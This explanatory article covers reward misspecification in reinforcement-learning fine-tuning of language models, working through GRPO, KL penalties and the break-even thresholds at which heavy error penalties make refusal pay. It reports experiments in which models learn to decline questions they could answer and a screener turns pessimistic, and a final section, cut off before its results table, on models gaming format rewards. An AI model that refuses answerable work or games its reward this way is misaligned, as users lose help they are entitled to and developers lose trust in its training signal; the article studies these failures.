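# Reward misspecification from composite reward functions in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

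## What is a composite reward, and how does it train a language model?

A composite reward is a single training score computed from several separate scores, usually as a weighted sum. Developers use composite rewards to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes the highly rated outputs more likely. One score may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it follows a required format, and a third whether it stays within a length limit. These scores are combined because the training algorithm needs one number per output. If the weights or penalties are too large or too small, the highest total can go to an output that does not do the task, such as a refusal or an almost empty answer. Researchers treat this as a form of reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward function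 scores highly and what its designer wants.

### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an output gives the probability of the whole output. The resulting probability distribution over outputs is called the policy, and it is what training changes. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, that every intermediate token typically gets a reward of zero and the finished response gets a single number.

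That number can come from a fixed rule, such as comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running unit tests on generated code. It can also come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on pairs of responses in which people or other models marked the better one, or from a language model prompted to act as a judge. A composite reward often mixes these kinds of score.

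To update the model, the trainer computes the parameter change that would raise the logarithm of a rollout's probability, then multiplies that change by a coefficient. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call this the gradient coefficient. Its sign determines whether the step makes the rollout more or less likely, and its magnitude determines how strongly. For an output with a probability of 0.20, adding 0.1 to the logarithm multiplies the probability by about 1.105, raising it to 0.221, while subtracting 0.1 lowers it to 0.181. Because probabilities sum to one, raising one output's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

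Most of the work below uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the coefficient is the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse a rollout scored than others for the same prompt. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) leaves aside GRPO's limits on large steps and factors the update into the advantage and a term that depends on the rollout's tokens and the current policy. All the information in the reward therefore reaches the model through one number per rollout.

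### What goes into the sum

With K components, the composite reward for an output is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where each r is a reward component, such as correctness or format, and each w is its weight. A penalty enters as a component with negative values. The list of component scores before weighting, [r₁, r₂, …, r_K], is the output's reward profile.

Developers add components because a correctness score does not penalize other faults. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives an example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on only two components, accuracy and format, with equal weight. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but the outputs were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward. Their ablation experiments showed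 that this reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people preferred the more readable text. A later training stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety on general queries.

*Magistral* (2025), a paper from the French company Mistral, states the value of each part of its reward more explicitly. An output that breaks the format rules gets 0 and is not graded further. An output that follows them gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if it keeps to one language throughout. A length penalty subtracts up to 0.1 as the output nears the maximum length.

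| Component | How the recipe scores it | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.9 if a rule-based checker accepts the answer or the code passes its tests | *Magistral* |
| Format | 0.1 for the required tags and answer box or code block | *Magistral* |
| Length | 0 up to a threshold, then a linear slide to −0.1 | *Magistral* |
| Language | Share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language | *DeepSeek-R1* |
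| Safety | Output of a model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Reward-model score for helpfulness | Output of a model trained on 66,000 preference pairs | *DeepSeek-R1* |

Mistral's cautious choice of weights ensures that, among outputs that pass the format check, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. A wrong answer that satisfies every other component earns 0.2, while a correct answer that runs too long and mixes languages still earns 0.9. Equal weights would not guarantee this order. The format check can reverse it, because a correct answer in the wrong layout earns 0, less than the 0.2 that a wrong answer in the right layout can earn.

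Weighted sums of this kind are common. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe fixed weights as the common way to combine rewards, and *DVAO* (2026), a paper on an alternative method, calls a weighted average of the components the usual solution. Such sums are also used outside mathematics and code. For open-ended question answering, the reward in *EAPO* (2026) adds a format check, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, a score for similarity of meaning and a language-model judge's rating of the reasoning. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a warning that applies to all of these sums: each auxiliary term needs calibration, and one with too large a weight can displace the main objective.

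### The advantage and the KL penalty

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares each rollout with that estimate. GRPO does without the additional network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in DeepSeek-R1) and compares each with its group:

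advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the first two rollouts more likely and the last two less likely, with equal weight. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator gets 0.58, and advantages of about ±0.87.) If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, whether 1 or 0, none would differ from the mean and the model would learn nothing from the group. Mistral drops such groups from its training batches.

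Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the advantages, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor. The weights therefore affect the advantages only through their ratios.

Many recipes also charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm of how much likelier each output is under the policy than under the reference. Wang and colleagues write the resulting objective as

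expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The coefficient β scales the penalty. In this form, an output that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model receives a penalty of β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. That is about 0.09 with the β of 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath, and about 0.002 with the β of 0.001 used in DeepSeek-R1. These figures give only a sense of scale, because GRPO applies the penalty token by token in the loss and leaves it out of the reward and the advantage.

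Unlike a penalty for a fault in the output, the KL penalty grows with the policy's distance from the reference model, whether the change is an improvement or a deterioration. A high β therefore slows useful learning as well as movement towards behaviour that the reward overvalues. In current recipes the penalty is often weak or absent. When DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1, it replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured only the movement since the last replacement. Mistral removed the penalty altogether, arguing that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO regardless and that keeping a copy of the reference model takes too much computation. With a weak penalty or none, the composite reward largely determines the policy that training produces.

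### Why a weight does not fix a component's influence

Giving correctness a weight of 0.9 and length a weight of 0.1 makes correctness count nine times as much only if both scores vary over the same range. Suppose correctness is scored 0 or 1 and length is scored from 0 to 100. Correctness can then change the total reward by at most 0.9, while length can change it by as much as 10. A wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right one if its length score is ten points higher, since 0.1 × 10 exceeds 0.9.

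A component's effective influence is its weight times the spread of its scores within a group of rollouts. If every rollout earns the full format score, that score raises the group mean by as much as it raises each reward, so it cancels out of the advantage whatever its weight. A component's influence can therefore change during training as the spread of its scores changes, even if the weights stay fixed.

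*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for very large groups and components that vary independently, the correlation between a component and the advantage equals the component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. The same formula covers weighted components because a fixed weight only rescales its component, as the analysis in *CorrGRPO* (2026) also assumes. *MO-GRPO* illustrates the result with two simulated rewards that have equal means but standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of √26, about 5.1, so the correlations with the advantage are about 0.2 and 0.98, and the reward with the smaller standard deviation hardly affects the update.

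Matters get worse when components conflict. The general formula adds the component's covariance with the others:

correlation with the advantage = (σᵢ² + covariance with the other components) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the component and σ is that of the total. If the two rewards still have standard deviations of 1 and 5 but now have a correlation of −0.3, their covariance is −1.5. The numerator for the narrower reward is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so that reward is negatively correlated with the advantage. On average, the update now favours outputs that score worse on this component, even though the designer gave it a positive weight.

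An experiment in the same paper fits this pattern. Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for translation accuracy and one for readability. In the training curves shown for one model, Sarashina, the readability reward had the larger spread throughout. For another, Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its outputs was a simplified sentence entirely in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. A language-model judge that played no part in training preferred the trained Llama to the original in only 35.6% of comparisons. Sarashina's accuracy score also fell, from 0.66 to 0.62, but the judge preferred the trained model 66% of the time.

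### What the sum discards

Even with the spreads corrected, summing the rewards discards how much each one contributed to the total. Yuan and colleagues give the simplest case. Suppose a profile lists the scores for correctness, format and length, in that order, with equal weights. A correct answer in the wrong format, [1,0,0], and a wrong answer in the right format, [0,1,0], both total 1, so GRPO treats them identically. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves generally that summing before the group comparison maps many different profiles to the same advantage.

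A group of four rollouts shows what this does to an update:

| Rollout | Correctness | Format | Length | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The update promotes the wrong answer B as strongly as the correct answer A, and suppresses the correct answer C as strongly as the wrong answer D. The advantage follows the format column exactly. Correctness has the same weight and spread as format, but in this group every correct answer is too long and every wrong one is short enough. The correctness and length components therefore cancel, and the update does not push the model towards correct answers.

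Unequal weights can separate profiles that would otherwise tie. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, each of the eight possible profiles of zeros and ones has a different total, and any correct answer outranks any wrong one. When scores vary continuously, as a reward model's rating does, some different profiles still tie under any weights. Even when all the totals differ, the update depends only on the totals, so a gain of 0.1 from better formatting changes a rollout's advantage as much as a gain of 0.1 from better reasoning.

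## How can a large penalty make rejecting or refusing the best-paying output?

A refusal contains no claim that a checker could mark wrong, so it avoids the penalty for wrong answers and, under many reward schemes, receives a reward of zero. If the penalty is large enough, the average reward for answering falls below zero. The policy with the highest expected reward then refuses, even if most of its answers would have been right.

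### When answering pays

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. A right answer earns b, a wrong answer loses c, and declining earns 0. The expected reward for answering is

pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive only if

p > c / (b + c)

With b = 1, the threshold is 0.5 when c = 1 and 10/11, or about 0.91, when c = 10. A model that is right 80% of the time earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per answer when c = 1 and 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 when c = 10. Unless it can identify which of its answers are wrong, it does best at c = 10 by declining every question. This model gives four right answers for every wrong one, so declining every question becomes better than answering every question once c exceeds 4.

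In a composite reward, a refusal may also score higher than an answer on other components, such as brevity or safety. If this advantage is worth d, the threshold rises to (c + d) / (b + c). With b and c both 1 and d at 0.2, the model needs to be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. If d is larger than b, the threshold is above 1, and even a model that is always right gets more reward by refusing. A length penalty that subtracts more than b from every full answer would have this effect.

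### Verdicts of accept or reject

Some tasks leave no room for a refusal because the model must choose between two verdicts. Résumé screening, which also features in the experiments below, is one of them. Here p is the probability that an application deserves acceptance, and there are four rewards:

- R_TP for accepting a suitable applicant (a true positive)
- R_FP for accepting an unsuitable one (a false positive)
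- R_TN for rejecting an unsuitable one (a true negative)
- R_FN for rejecting a suitable one (a false negative)

Accepting earns pR_TP + (1 − p)R_FP on average, and rejecting earns pR_FN + (1 − p)R_TN. As long as the right verdict always earns more than the wrong one, accepting pays if

p > (R_TN − R_FP) / ((R_TN − R_FP) + (R_TP − R_FN))

If right verdicts earn 1 and wrong ones −1, accepting has the higher expected reward only when the probability that accepting is right exceeds 2/4 = 0.5. Changing only the false-positive reward, from −1 to −10, raises this threshold to 11/13, or about 0.85.

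Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are suitable. A fairly good screener accepts 40 people, of whom 32 are suitable, and rejects the other 60, of whom 8 are suitable. A second screener rejects everyone.

| Outcome | Reward each | Good screener | Rejects everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | +1 | 32 | 0 |
| False positive | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| True negative | +1 | 52 | 60 |
| False negative | −1 | 8 | 40 |
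| Total reward | | −4 | +20 |

The good screener gives the right verdict in 84 cases and the screener that rejects everybody does so in 60, yet rejecting everybody earns 24 points more. If the reward for a false positive were −1, the good screener would earn 68 points and the one that rejects everybody would still earn 20.

### Where the thresholds come from

The two-verdict formula belongs to cost-sensitive classification, which studies decisions where some errors are worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives it with costs in place of rewards. The best prediction has the lowest expected cost, and it may not be the most probable one. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

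In Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment only if the chance that it is legitimate exceeds about 85%, and a $1,000 payment only if that chance exceeds about 96%.

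Elkan also shows that multiplying all the costs by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the best decisions unchanged. If one verdict's cost is no higher than another's whatever the truth is, there is never a reason to give the other verdict. The refusal described above, which scores higher than even a correct answer, is an example.

The formula for declining goes back to the reject option in pattern recognition. There, "reject" means withholding a verdict, unlike a résumé screener's "reject", which is a verdict. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for a system that can abstain. A later paper, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, states Chow's model in terms of costs, with the classifier abstaining when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of abstaining. With b = 1 and c = 10,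 a refusal earns 1 less than a right answer and an error earns 11 less, so abstaining is better when 11(1 − p) > 1, which again gives the threshold of 0.91.

### Choosing the penalty from a confidence target

The same relation can run in the other direction, from a desired threshold to a penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this for tests of language models. Each question would carry an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t). Putting b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t) into the formula above gives a threshold of exactly t. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 thus need penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle value, but its own formula gives 3.)

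Kalai and colleagues want to correct the opposite fault. Most of the benchmarks they examined give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". This amounts to a target of t = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) shows that a penalty of L for errors is equivalent to a reward of L/(1 + L) for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A penalty of 10 therefore creates the same incentive as a reward of 0.91 for every refusal. A developer might well choose that penalty even if they would never reward refusals so highly.

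The 2026 paper also reports a test of four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose. But at settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a model that declined every question would have beaten them.

### What the KL penalty changes

These thresholds identify the option with the higher expected reward, but they leave out the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

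optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Adding a little probability to an output raises the expected reward at a rate equal to that output's reward, but it also raises the KL penalty at a rate of β × (ln(policy probability / reference probability) + 1). At the optimum, moving probability from one output to another can't bring a net gain, so the reward minus β × ln(policy probability / reference probability) must be the same for every output. Solving for the policy probability gives the formula.

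*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this exponential form to control theory in the 2000s and notes that language-model research largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for each prompt separately, both for rewards learned from human feedback and for rewards a program can verify.

Take again the model that is right 80% of the time, with b = 1 and c = 10, and assume that it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Training can then change how often the model answers but not how often its answers are right. An answer is worth −1.2 on average and a refusal 0. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of refusal by

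exp((0 − (−1.2)) / 0.1) = exp(12) ≈ 163,000

If the reference model refuses 0.1% of the time, the odds of refusal start at 1 to 999 and end at about 163 to 1, which is a refusal probability of about 99.4%.

Smaller penalties show how abruptly this happens. The other values in this table are the same as before:

| Penalty c | Average reward for answering | Refusals at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 0.0002% |
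| 4 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 6 | −0.4 | 5% |
| 7 | −0.6 | 29% |
| 8 | −0.8 | 75% |
| 10 | −1.2 | 99.4% |

Refusing has the higher expected reward once c exceeds 4, but the KL penalty keeps refusals in the minority until c reaches about 7.5. Raising c from 4 to 6 would increase refusals only modestly, but raising it again to 8 would make refusal the usual response.

A stronger KL penalty would prevent the collapse in this example. With c = 10 and β = 1, refusals rise only from 0.1% to about 0.3%, though such a high β would also limit useful learning. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference model supports, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Korbak and colleagues distinguish this concentration from misspecification, since even with a perfect reward, a policy trained without a KL penalty would concentrate on its few best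 outputs. In this example, refusal is the highest-reward output because the penalty c is so large.

### What the worked case assumes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it could do so perfectly, the formula would apply to right and wrong answers separately. Before division by Z, right answers would have a weight of 0.799 × exp(10), or about 17,600, compared with 0.001 for refusals and almost zero for wrong answers. The same penalty would then produce a model that almost always answers correctly.

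Real models fall between these extremes. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on half of the questions and 62% on the other half, which still averages 80%, and that it can tell the halves apart. With c = 10, the expected reward for answering is 0.78 on the easier half and −3.18 on the harder half. Answering only the easier half earns an average of 0.39 per question, compared with 0 for refusing everything and −1.2 for answering everything. A model that refuses everything has therefore failed to learn the best policy, which is to answer selectively.

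The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, in practice, nobody finds the exact optimum by enumerating all possible responses. Training can directly reinforce only the refusals it samples. With a refusal rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a refusal. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so its β does not correspond directly to the β in the formula.

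A single group of 16 rollouts shows how a model can begin to move towards refusal. Suppose 12 rollouts are right and earn 1 each, 3 are wrong and earn −10 each, and 1 is a refusal and earns 0. The rewards add up to 12 − 30 + 0 = −18, so the mean is −1.125 and the refusal is 1.125 above it. Each right answer is 2.125 above the mean and each wrong answer is 8.875 below it, so the deviations of the 15 answers add up to −1.125.

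If the model can learn what separates right answers from wrong ones, the update improves its accuracy. If it can't, the pushes for and against particular answers largely cancel, leaving a small push away from answering and an equal one towards refusing. This push can occur again with each further refusal in later groups.

### When caution is worth its price

A penalty of 10 is the right size if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. A model that is right 80% of the time should then decline and leave the question to a person or a better system. Kalai and colleagues (2025) contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false statement about an elevator's capacity, which could do far more damage. They concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but call this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.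 Harm can also vary within a single application. In Elkan's example of card payments, the threshold depends on the amount at stake, so one fixed penalty would be too lenient for some payments and too strict for others.

The reward for refusing also needs a justification. A score of zero implies that an unanswered question leaves the user no worse off than before. If someone else must then do the work, and this counts as a loss of 0.5, the true threshold with b = 1 and c = 10 falls from 0.91 to 9.5/11, or about 0.86. To keep the values consistent, Elkan recommends measuring every outcome as a gain or loss from the same baseline, the situation before the decision.

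The penalty is therefore too large only relative to the actual harm errors do to the designer. If a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, the designer of the 80% model gains an average of 0.6 per question answered. Under a training penalty of 10, switching from answering to refusing loses that 0.6 but raises the average training reward by 1.2 per question.

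## What have experiments with heavy penalties found?

### A résumé screener that became pessimistic

Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, trained a small language model to screen job applications and report that heavy penalties made it too negative. Their model is a version of Qwen2 with about 0.5 billion parameters, and it returns a numerical score and a verdict of SELECTED or REJECTED. The researchers generated 3,000 artificial examples from templates and rules, with equal numbers of approvals and rejections. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on 2,700 of the examples and kept 300 for validation. They then ran GRPO for 337 steps on the same 3,000 examples, with this reward:

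| Component | Weight | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Status (the verdict) | 0.40 | +2 true positive, 0 true negative, −1 false positive, −2 false negative |
| Score accuracy | 0.20 | +1 if the score matches the expected one, 0 if it is only consistent, −1 if it is invalid or illogical |
| Skills matching | 0.20 | +1 for a match of 75% or more, 0 for 40–74%, −1 for less or for no data |
| Experience | 0.20 | +1 if score and verdict fit the candidate's level, 0 if they partly fit, −1 if they do not |

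The researchers write that "overly aggressive penalty ranges" in early experiments caused pessimistic behaviour and that more moderate ranges gave stable training. They don't publish the ranges they abandoned, the share of applicants that the pessimistic model rejected, or any other measurement of the failure. They also adjusted the training settings as they experimented, so the penalties may not have been the only cause.

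The status scores they settled on favour acceptance. By the two-verdict formula above, accepting pays if p exceeds

(0 + 1) / ((0 + 1) + (2 + 2)) = 0.2

The weight of 0.40 does not change this threshold, but the other components also depend partly on the verdict and could shift it. For example, a false-positive score of −10 would raise the threshold to 10/14, or about 0.71. An applicant with an even chance of being suitable would then be clearly rejected instead of clearly accepted.

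Jain and colleagues tested the model on 104 new cases. After GRPO it made 43 correct rejections and no false acceptances, which leaves 61 suitable applicants. Its recall, the share of suitable applicants it accepted, was 0.85. That means 52 acceptances and 9 rejections, since 52/61 is 0.852. Before GRPO, the model had accepted two unsuitable applicants, and its accuracy of 89.4% corresponds to 93 correct verdicts. The full counts are therefore:

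| | Supervised model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 52 | 52 |
| False positives | 2 | 0 |
| True negatives | 41 | 43 |
| False negatives | 9 | 9 |
| Correct verdicts | 93 of 104 (89.4%) | 95 of 104 (91.3%) |

The paper gives the second accuracy as 91.4%, a small rounding error. Both of its F1 scores, 0.9043 and 0.9204, also match the counts. (F1 combines precision and recall. It equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number and all the errors.) However, the paper's conclusion puts the model's ability to predict selected candidates at 98%, which matches neither the recall (85%) nor the precision (100%).

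GRPO thus corrected two false acceptances. All nine remaining errors are rejections of qualified candidates, which the reward penalizes most. Two corrections are weak evidence that GRPO helped, because if it had no real effect and each changed verdict was equally likely to be better or worse, both would be better a quarter of the time. Even with no errors among 43 unsuitable applicants, the true rate of false acceptances could be as high as about 7%.

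For the same counts, the status scores give the refined model 52 × 2 − 9 × 2 = 86 points before weighting. Accepting everybody would earn 61 × 2 − 43 = 79, and rejecting everybody would earn −122, because each rejected suitable applicant loses the model 2 points. Rejecting everybody would outscore the supervised model, which made two false acceptances, only if the false-positive penalty exceeded 104. If the early settings did produce blanket rejection, a larger false-positive penalty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

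### Penalties on either side of the break-even point

Other researchers have varied the penalty for a wrong answer and counted how often the model declined to answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests the threshold directly, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The prompt allows the model to write "I don't know". A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong or unreadable answer loses c. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so the threshold at which answering everything earns the same on average as always declining is c = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

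| Penalty c | Multiple of the break-even penalty | Problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | at least 99% (both runs) |

The original model declined 2% of the problems. At the highest penalty, the trained models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At that penalty, answering earns more reward on average than declining if the model is right more than 90% of the time, so answering was probably the better choice for most of these problems.

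The model had not stopped answering by the end of the run at 1.25 times the break-even penalty, so the threshold does not reliably predict the result of a short training run. One possible reason is that answering everything lost only about 0.18 per problem at this penalty, compared with 2.10 at the highest. Another is that training can improve the answers, and once more than 75% of them are right, this run's penalty of 2.93 no longer makes answering a loss. With only one run at this setting, it is unclear which reason matters more, or whether the model would have stopped answering later.

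### From selective answers to none

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested a wider range of penalties on logic puzzles where each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who does which. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 80,000 puzzles, two thirds of them easy, with the same rewards for right answers and refusals. They used no KL penalty and penalized outputs in the wrong format half as much as wrong answers.

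With no penalty for errors, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly and almost never declined. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. The models declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart. At a penalty of 10, the model was at first far too cautious, declining 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them, but still declined more than 95% of the hard ones.

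According to the main text, the model ended up declining every puzzle at a penalty of 20. A figure caption in the appendix states only that the model answered fewer puzzles in that run, so it may still have answered some.

Mohamadi and colleagues also scored the model trained at a penalty of 10 with a penalty of 20 per error. It averaged 0.559 per puzzle, compared with 0 for declining every puzzle. The same model could therefore learn a much better policy for a penalty of 20 than declining everything. If training at that penalty did end in complete refusal, it failed even to maximize the specified reward.

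The researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Penalty | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removes about six wrong answers for every right answer lost, but raising it from 5 to 10 loses nearly eight right answers for every wrong one removed.

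Whether raising the training penalty from 5 to 10 is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are in practice. If each error subtracts 10 from the score, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.392 per problem, and the one trained with a penalty of 5 averages 0.282. If each error subtracts only 1, the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.615, compared with 0.818 for the one trained with a penalty of 1. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report.

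### How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

A model that declines problems it reliably solves is losing reward, so some other force must be pushing it towards refusal. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. They describe the choice between answering and declining by a number v, with the probability of answering given by σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Training pushes v by an amount proportional to

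σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [p − (1 − p)c − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the square brackets are the expected reward for answering. The third is the KL penalty's pull towards v₀, the value in the reference model.

If each question had its own v, this would cause no lasting trouble. Questions that the model usually gets right would have a positive expected reward, and training would keep it answering them. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, and the model is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. Answering earns 0.73 on average for the first half and −2.85 for the second. The average across both halves is about −1.06, so an adjustment that affects them equally lowers the probability of answering on all questions.

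The factor σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) then makes recovery slow. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.008 when it answers 0.8% of the time, and 0.00002 when it answers 0.002% of the time. The factor multiplies the whole bracket, so it weakens both the KL penalty's pull back towards answering and the reward's push. The KL penalty still affects where the two would balance, but it does little to bring a collapsed model back to that point.

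Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on trivia questions. They mixed questions the model usually answered correctly with questions it usually got wrong, so that answering every question lost reward on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or declined. They then measured how likely the model was to answer 500 new questions of the easier kind.

Within ten training steps, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. The model had not lost the knowledge, since it was right 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control experiment, they removed only the reward-based updates from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This indicates that the updates on hard questions pushed the model towards refusing the easy ones too.

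A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still declined many questions. A training run of a few hundred steps, such as those described above, would have ended before the recovery.

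Che and colleagues built their training mixtures to meet the conditions for collapse, so their runs show that collapse can happen and how, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. They also restricted the choice to a single token, so they did not test models that can refuse in their own words at any point in an answer.

### A mild penalty that helped

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty the same size as the reward, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with access to retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A second version, trained with a reward that scored declining as badly as a wrong answer, gave 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong ones, and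 almost never declined.

They also changed the reward for declining while keeping the other two values fixed. By the formula above, this moves the threshold for answering:

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a positive reward for abstaining encourages models to abstain too often. They score models by right answers minus wrong ones. The model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores 34.7, and the one trained with 0 scores 37.2. But this measure gives refusals no value. If a refusal were worth half as much to the user as a right answer, the more cautious +0.5 model would score higher, at about 51.5 against 49.2.

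The researchers also found that a model can become too cautious without any penalty. Using a supervised method called R-Tuning, they marked the questions that the model never got right in 256 attempts and trained it to answer them with "I don't know". On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, the model then declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. Before this training, it had solved 83.0%. The model trained with the mild penalty declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

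### Penalties for format and length

Some penalties target the form of an output, so the model can avoid them and still do the task. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) used two such penalties in training models on multiple-choice medical questions. The prompt asked for reasoning inside one pair of tags and the chosen letter inside another. Models sometimes put the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, or wrote their reasoning before the block began.

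The main reward component gives 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 when both the answer and the format are wrong. The formula doesn't specify a value for a right answer in the wrong format. The first penalty, with a weight of 0.5, applies when the reasoning block is too similar to phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second, with a weight of 0.3, applies when too many words come before the block.

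The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions each and tested them on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from a different health benchmark. The table compares models trained without and with the penalties:
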